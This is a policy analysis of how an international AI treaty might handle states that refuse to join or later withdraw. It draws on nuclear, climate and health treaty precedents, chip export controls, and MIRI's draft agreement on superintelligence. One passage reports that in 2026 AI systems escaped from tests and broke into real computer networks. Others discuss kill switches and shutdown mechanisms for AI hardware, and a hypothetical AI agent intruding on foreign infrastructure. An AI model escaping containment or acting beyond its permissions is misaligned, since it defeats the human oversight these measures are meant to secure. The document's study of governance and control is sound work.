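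A simple majority may not be enough to put the rules into effect, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains. Panama and Liberia, which together register roughly 30% of the world's tonnage, sided with the United States and Saudi Arabia at the latest talks, an observer told cash.ch (*Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, 2026). American pressure has so far delayed the charge by two years but has not produced a majority for scrapping it.

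### Terms for leaving

Exit terms apply only to states that have joined. They can delay withdrawal, require the departing state to give its reasons or return what it gained as a member, keep inspectors in place, or hold the state responsible for what it did before leaving.

Notice periods for withdrawal vary. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the nuclear test-ban treaty six months', while a party to the Montreal Protocol must wait four years after taking on its obligations and then give a year's notice. Even a long notice period is of little use to the other parties if the departing state stops cooperating before it ends, as the United States did with Paris and WHO in 2025.

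Requiring states to give reasons for withdrawing has not stopped any of them from leaving. The United States, like North Korea, had to cite extraordinary events to withdraw, and it did so without difficulty when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The requirement may still help other governments agree on a response, because it gives them specific claims to dispute.

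Requiring a state that leaves to return supplies takes away part of what it gained by joining. Since 1978, American law has required most nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States a right to demand such returns. The right is hard to enforce, since a supplier can't remove a working power reactor without the owner's consent. It would also have done little about North Korea, which built its plutonium reactor itself and bought its centrifuges on the black market.

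Continuing inspections after a state leaves would probably help more. The standard safeguards agreement for NPT parties lasts only as long as the state stays in the treaty, so a state that leaves can lawfully end inspections, even of equipment it received because it was a member. An older kind of agreement covers particular facilities and materials for as long as they are in use. Drafters could require the older kind as a backup that takes effect if the state leaves.

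Liability for conduct before withdrawal has had some success where a court or tribunal has jurisdiction. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, but the Court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed there while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the Court's warrant and sent him to The Hague, because a later government was willing to cooperate.

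The Energy Charter Treaty goes further and protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016. The next year the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim against Italy over a refused drilling permit, and in 2022 the company won about €190 million. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, but Italy's exit had not protected it from the claim. Private companies had a reason to sue and a tribunal that could hear their claims, and arms control treaties usually provide neither.

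### Why the proposals for the NPT stalled

North Korea's exit in 2003 prompted many proposals to tighten the NPT's withdrawal clause. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General said that any notice of withdrawal should lead to an immediate check, ordered by the Security Council if necessary, on whether the state had complied with the treaty. France, Germany and then the EU proposed that a departing state should stay responsible for earlier breaches and lose the use of nuclear supplies it had received as a party.

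Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the UN Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance. It would require any state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA had found it in breach to keep accepting inspections. A permanent member could then no longer protect an ally by vetoing a response after the ally withdrew. The Council has never adopted such a resolution.

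In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, the UN Security Council undertook to address without delay any state's notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also urged nuclear suppliers to write continued safeguards into their export contracts, and encouraged them to include a right to take back the material and equipment they had supplied. The resolution does not require suppliers to include either term.

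The NPT's own parties have agreed on even less. Amending the treaty requires the consent of a majority of parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Supporters therefore sought an agreed interpretation at the treaty's review conferences, which decide by consensus. Iran, Egypt and many other non-aligned countries objected that withdrawal is a sovereign right and that the proposals would in effect amend the treaty. They also saw no reason to accept new duties while the nuclear powers were failing to disarm and Israel remained outside the treaty. The 2010 conference recorded the different views without choosing between them, and no later conference has settled the matter.

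Governments could probably have included stricter terms more easily when they wrote the treaty, because they were still bargaining over everything else. By 2003, the parties that the proposals would have restrained already had the right to leave and nothing to gain by giving it up.

### Do harsh exit terms keep states from joining?

The main objection to strict exit terms is that governments will refuse to join a treaty they cannot easily leave. The United States joined WHO only after reserving the right to withdraw. The NPT was originally limited to 25 years, partly because Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently. Barrett adds that states facing tougher penalties may join but insist on weaker obligations, so that the penalties never apply.

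The game suggests that this risk is greatest with large economies. Suppose strict exit terms add 3 to the net cost of joining. A state that loses 0.15 per restriction now joins once there are more than 80 members instead of 60, so a treaty with wide support would still attract it. A state that loses 0.05 would never join, because it would need more than 240 members and there are only 194 other states.

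How much exit terms burden a state arguably depends on which ones drafters choose. A state that intends to comply loses little by agreeing that, if it leaves, it will still answer for earlier breaches or keep inspectors at a plant it received through the treaty. A fixed exit fee or a ten-year notice period burdens states whether or not they intend to comply. Drafters can also put the terms into supply contracts, as Resolution 1887 suggested, so that a state accepts them only when it receives something in return.

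A state's refusal to promise that inspectors can stay after it leaves is also useful information, because others may reasonably suspect that it wants to keep the option of doing what North Korea did. That suspicion is a better reason to design a treaty that can work without the state than one that depends on it.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment offers some evidence that states might accept a commitment once they see it work. In the first vote, significantly fewer groups chose to link trade and cooperation under the rule that locked supporters in for five rounds. The difference disappeared in later votes, as support grew under that rule and wavered under the other. But the two rules required different numbers of votes, so the lock-in may not explain the change. The students could also vote again after every five rounds, whereas a government that joins a treaty with a ten-year notice period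 is bound for much longer.

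## The powers an AI treaty would have to reach and what they have agreed so far

American and Chinese companies develop the world's strongest AI models, so a treaty that either country stayed out of would miss much of what it was meant to control. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had 15%. These shares are rough because the group could identify only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, but no other country has a share close to either of theirs.

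A few other countries matter because they help make the specialised chips needed to train and run advanced AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory, and Japan supplies other equipment and materials. Taiwan probably could not join a treaty and would have to apply the rules through its own laws, as it did with the Montreal Protocol.

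The United States and China are also the states most likely to refuse an AI treaty, since they have the most to give up. The American exits from the Paris Agreement and the WHO are better precedents than North Korea for how either would behave outside a treaty, because the remaining members had little to withhold from the country that left. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea, but it could not do the same to the United States or China.

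A US withdrawal would hurt an AI treaty more than it hurt the Paris Agreement. Larch and Wanner estimate that the American pledge made up less than a third of the emissions cut planned under Paris, so most of the planned cut remained. Without the United States, an AI treaty would cover only a minority of the world's computing power.

### The agreements that exist

| Agreement | Date | United States | China | What it asks |
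|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Recognise the risks of advanced AI and keep cooperating |
| Council of Europe convention | Open since September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Principles such as openness and inclusion |
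| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary initiatives |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Explore an international institution that can verify compliance |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Warn each other of serious AI incidents |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Outside testing, incident warnings, ways to shut systems down |

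Only the Council of Europe's convention is meant to be legally binding. Both powers have accepted texts that require very little of them, and they have made an arrangement with each other.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies from the United States, China and elsewhere made voluntary safety commitments, and governments planned to agree at the next summit on levels of risk that would require international action. They did not reach that agreement in Paris, according to TVC News' *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit* (2025). Instead, 58 countries signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). The statement covered only civil uses of AI.

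The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, while Britain complained that the statement said too little about global governance and national security. Weakening a text can therefore lose one government's support without gaining another's.

### The Council of Europe's convention

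The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. Parties must ensure that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, and must have rules on transparency and oversight, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be, and it excludes national defence.

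It also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all advanced AI. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures".

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but only the EU had ratified it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of at least three months (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more states ratified in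 December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States on the day it opened for signature. Signing obliges the country not to defeat the convention's purpose, but the current government could end that obligation by sending a letter.

### The Paris Call and the UN

Concern grew in 2026 after AI systems escaped from tests and broke into real computer networks. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes certain capability levels (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

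The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as the first signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

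Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. The fullest account of the commitments is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026):

- Developers will publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their most advanced models, let qualified independent experts test them, and keep a way to shut them down.
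- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- Signatories will work on a common way to assess risks, including attacks with biological or nuclear material and loss of control over AI. They will put the results that are not sensitive in a public repository.
- They will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and consider creating a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

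Nobody can enforce what the powers have agreed so far. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that voluntary standards for AI had already failed.

Some American companies have signed the Paris Call even though their government has not. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the EU required this, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to comply, whatever the US government's position. The requirement would be a trade measure like those in the previous section, and the United States would probably threaten to retaliate, as it did over the shipping charge.

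The UN has moved more slowly. In September 2025 it launched a regular dialogue among governments on AI and began recruiting a panel of 40 experts. Guterres described the panel as an early warning system (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American objections. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

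Governments have gone a little further on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules. Experts have two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Leaving that question open may have allowed both to accept the talks.

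### What the United States rejects and what it accepts

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). He also said "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN a year earlier.

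The US government has turned down even modest cooperation with allies. In autumn 2026 France proposed that the G7 countries set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The six members other than the United States were ready to issue a joint statement, but the US government wanted to finish its own assessment first. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). France intends to try again in December.

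In 2026, the United States began negotiating with China about AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said "the two AI superpowers" would work on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He said the talks were possible because "we are in the lead" (quoted in Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

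The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the first country's government needed to show that it had not ordered an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

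The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The evidence for the specific military promise is therefore mainly Bessent's account. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

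Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the same meeting in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is consistent if he objects to oversight by countries that don't build advanced AI, but not to every arrangement with a rival that does.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, give the fullest argument for staying out of an AI treaty. They say that authoritarian states would either sign and cheat or refuse to sign, then catch up while the United States held back. They also think verification would fail. Nuclear inspectors could look for scarce, bulky equipment, but AI inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies would be very unlikely to grant.

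The first argument is a good reason to reject a treaty that binds only the United States, but a weaker reason to reject one that takes effect only if China joins and lets each side verify the other's compliance. On verification, some companies have since promised to admit outside testers, though admitting a rival government's inspectors would be much harder. McBride and Thierer also expect the cost of training advanced AI to fall quickly, which would make training harder to monitor. For now, the most advanced systems need huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, and American export controls also depend on this.

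### What China proposes

China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. The proposal emphasizes sharing AI with developing countries. In July 2026 Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, Gulf News reports.

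China gives up little by making these proposals. A country that is behind in AI gains from sharing technology and from any rule that slows the leader, and it would have more influence over a body it had founded. China has been less willing to sign specific commitments. It joined neither the September call for an institution with verification nor the Paris Call, and McBride and Thierer note that it refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. It has not yet shown that it would let foreigners inspect its data centres.

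### Companies that want to slow down

Some of the strongest pressure for an agreement comes from the American companies that a treaty would restrict. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the day after Trump rejected AI oversight, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, went to the UN to ask for it, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

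In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes domestic rules under which the government could block risky training and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. It is reasonable to suspect this of any rule that market leaders propose, but slower progress would also hurt those leaders a great deal. In September Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly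 on self-regulation.

Company support would make it easier for a future president to join a treaty, much as the chemical industry's support helped the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate. But company support cannot replace the government's consent, and no company can promise what its foreign competitors will do.

### Export controls on chips

The United States already denies China some of the compute it wants, in order to stay ahead rather than to get China to join a treaty. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American lobbying. The controls resemble those on nuclear supplies, except that the United States sets most of the rules and can relax them when it likes.

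Trump did relax them in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. In November 2026, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China may buy. Trump has suggested that China could get Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken those too, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

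Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. A US rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Head Topics reports that it covers shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

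### How far the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls. Without them, Chinese companies might still have been behind because they have less money to spend, or they might have bought all the chips they wanted and overtaken the Americans.

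There is more direct evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas data centres entirely. All of these sources have an interest in describing the controls as effective or harmful, but Moonshot's forecast is specific enough to check over the next year.

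Chinese developers have also adapted. DeepSeek trained a model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and in January 2025 the model roughly matched a system OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s since they became available, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. AsiaOne reports that he thinks those chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls could matter more as AI needs more computing power, but if not, they will have helped create a supplier outside American control, as Canada's refusal to help India encouraged India to build its own reactors.

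On this evidence, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, though this estimate is very uncertain. They have not made China accept any limit on the AI it builds, but the US government has not clearly offered to lift them in exchange for such a limit.

It would be much harder to deny supplies to the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could cause severe shortages if they acted together, but they depend on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. China has more freedom to act. After it tightened its controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) in October 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could restrict these exports again in response to the November chip rule, though that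 would wreck the current trade truce, according to an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The 2025 episode shows that restricting supplies can get Washington to suspend one export rule, but limiting its own AI development would be a far larger concession.

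## Drafting an AI treaty for states that stay out or leave

Existing AI agreements do little about states that refuse to join or later leave. The fullest text that addresses such states is a draft agreement of fifteen articles, published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to wipe out humanity. The draft would stop countries from building superintelligence until they knew how to do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to accept it yet.

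### Limits on training

The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

- Up to 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve.
- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or retrain an older one with more than 10^23.

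By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times as many operations as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and because developers keep getting more out of the same number of operations. Parties could keep using the models they already had.

Parties would also have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Someone with fewer chips could secretly pass the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

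New START is the best precedent for numerical limits, since the United States and Russia both kept to its caps on warheads. But each side could respond to a breach by adding warheads, whereas a state that won a race to superintelligence might leave its rivals no time to respond.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

Inspectors could count North Korea's 8,000 fuel rods and seal them in containers, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Some developers have published the weights of powerful models, so a non-party can download one instead of training its own. The draft limits how far parties may retrain these models, but a non-party with enough chips could retrain them beyond those limits.

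Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, would reach the level of ability that takes 10^24 today. Progress can come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

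The draft therefore restricts research too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, lists the restricted subjects. They include more efficient training methods, faster AI chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The United States has kept nuclear weapons research secret by law since 1946, but other countries still worked out how to build the weapons. Researchers in a state outside the treaty would be free to continue the restricted AI research, and their results could spread.

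New evidence suggests that limits on training would achieve less now than when MIRI published the draft. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how Anthropic does its research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. Most of the acceleration came from using AI, mainly to assist human researchers. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would need more intrusive inspections.

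AI is also worth far more commercially than weapons-grade uranium, which has almost no civilian market. This makes losing access to chips a heavier penalty for a non-party, but it also gives smugglers more to gain and chip companies more reason to lobby against the treaty, since they would lose customers.

The concentrated supply of chips helps a treaty. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its power lines and waste heat show up in satellite images. But groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

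Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so North Korea could keep its plutonium and wait. Chips go out of date within a few years. A state outside the treaty that could not buy new ones would fall further behind its rivals in computing power each year, though better algorithms might make up some of the difference.

A nuclear treaty can also survive several failures. Four states have built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and many experts still consider the treaty a success. *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a single superintelligence built by a non-party to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would have failed.

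### Denying chips to non-parties

Article VI of MIRI's draft would normally bar parties from selling AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Even a party could buy the machines only if the United States and China both agreed, because otherwise a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention show that suppliers can agree on such rules and apply them for decades. The main evidence against relying on them is India, which learned to build its own reactors and later won an exemption. China already makes some of its own AI chips.

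The rule would put the most pressure on middle-sized countries that import all their chips. It would put much less on the United States, because the chip-making countries would seriously harm themselves by cutting it off.

The Montreal Protocol exempted non-parties that followed its rules. MIRI's draft is stricter. Under Article I, only parties may own chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Drafters could instead let any non-party buy chips if it kept to the training limits and admitted inspectors. That would appeal to governments that object more to an international body than to the limits.

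Non-parties could still rent chips in a party's data centres, where inspectors would monitor their use. Drafters should keep this option because parties could attach conditions to the rental and end it as soon as a customer broke them, whereas they cannot take back a chip they have sold.

### A duty not to get in the way

The NPT forbids its parties to help other states get nuclear weapons. Article I of MIRI's draft goes further by requiring each party to "assist, or not impede" other parties' reasonable measures to stop a non-party from building superintelligence.

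North Korea's case shows why drafters might want a clause like this one. Russia broke no duty under the NPT when it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024. If the NPT had contained such a clause, other governments could at least have called the veto a breach. Russia would have replied that its veto comes from the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, and it would probably have voted the same way.

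Israel's case counts against the clause. The United States is a party to the NPT, yet it has helped Israel keep quiet about its weapons for 57 years. If a close ally of the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, its protector could call the other parties' measures unreasonable. Nobody could overrule it, because the United States and China are initially the only members of the draft's Executive Council, and they decide by consensus.

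### Force against a non-party

Article XII applies when parties have credible evidence that any state, party or not, is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and they may not take territory or try to change the government.

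Such an attack would probably be illegal under current law. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", or when the Security Council authorises it. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that may arise later. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would arrive too fast and do too much damage for states to wait. Israel made a similar argument after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Council could not have condemned the 2025 strikes on Iran, because the United States took part in them and has a veto.

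The treaty cannot make force lawful. Its parties can promise not to treat each other's attacks as aggression, but non-parties have made no such promise, and the UN Charter would override the treaty in any case. The position of a former party is slightly less clear, because it once agreed to Article XV, under which states can still be attacked after they leave. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force in advance, and a government that left would surely say it had withdrawn its consent.

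Force may also fail. After the Osirak strike, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in 2011. The strikes on Iran damaged its nuclear sites, but the IAEA no longer knows where the enriched uranium is. Bombing a data centre would not destroy model weights already copied elsewhere.

An attack on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The United States held back from bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs, far fewer than China or the United States has now.

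The article could also put governments off joining. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few known facilities partly because other parties could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. Chinese or American generals would see those facilities as targets for the other side. Iran has complained since 2025 that staying in the NPT did not protect its inspected sites from attack.

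MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, replies that governments which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them other measures to try first. Scher and colleagues add that a clear warning deters better than a vague one. Both points are reasonable, but the warning would also give a hostile non-party a reason to hide its data centres and strengthen its defences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the use of force implicit, as similar agreements often do. That seems better, because the treaty article on force raises legal objections without giving parties any power they lack now.

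### Would a great power hand over its chips?

Article XV lets a state leave on the same grounds as the NPT does, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year, under both MIRI's draft and Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the state must either move its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines out of its territory and into approved control, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for such terms.

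States have broken much easier promises when they withdrew. North Korea kept its plutonium, and the United States did not pay the $260.6 million it owed WHO. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips for a single data centre would cost about $3 billion, roughly 12 times the US debt to WHO.

A government that left the treaty to build superintelligence would have to give up the means of building it, which is a bigger obstacle than the money. The closest thing to a precedent is from the 1990s, when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. But they were weak new states that wanted Western aid and recognition, and they were joining a treaty rather than leaving one. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which gives other states a reason not to follow their example.

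The clause could still help the remaining parties. NPT parties have argued since 2003 about whether North Korea properly left. Under the clause, a state that refused to hand over its chips would clearly be in breach, perhaps months before it had trained anything dangerous, and other governments could respond without first debating its intentions.

Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make the chips useless to a state that leaves:

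- The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that shut the chips down for good.
- New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- Parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

Requiring regular approvals has an advantage over seals, because chips stop working if nobody renews the approval. North Korea only had to break a seal, while a state with locked chips would have to defeat the lock. But no lock yet exists that could resist a determined government, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. Neither great power is likely to let its rival switch off the computers its own economy and armed forces depend on. Smaller parties might accept locks as a condition of buying chips, much as buyers of nuclear equipment accept safeguards.

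### Twelve months' notice at the present pace

The faster AI improves, the less time a notice period effectively gives other governments. The table multiplies each period by 1.9, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, to show how long the same progress would have taken before October 2025. The ranges use the estimate's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Period | Length | Time the same progress took at the earlier pace |
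|---|---|---|
| Notice under the NPT | 3 months | About 6 months (4.5 to 8.4) |
| Notice under MIRI's draft | 12 months | About 23 months (18 to 34) |
| North Korea's exit to its first nuclear test | 45 months | About 7 years (5.6 to 10.5) |

A year's notice therefore allows nearly two years of progress at the 2025 pace. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026. A state that gave notice with its chips and researchers in place could train several models before its withdrawal took effect. By contrast, North Korea took 45 months to test a nuclear weapon after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it already had the fuel rods.

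Another measure suggests an even faster pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, based on how long they take a human expert. GPT-5, added in August 2025, managed tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the best model's figure was 16 hours by then, it had grown sevenfold in nine months. At that rate, it would nearly double in a 3-month notice period and grow about 13-fold in 12 months.

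These figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10%, and the growth rate is what matters for a notice period. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) raises a more serious objection. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and OpenAI's figures grew more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

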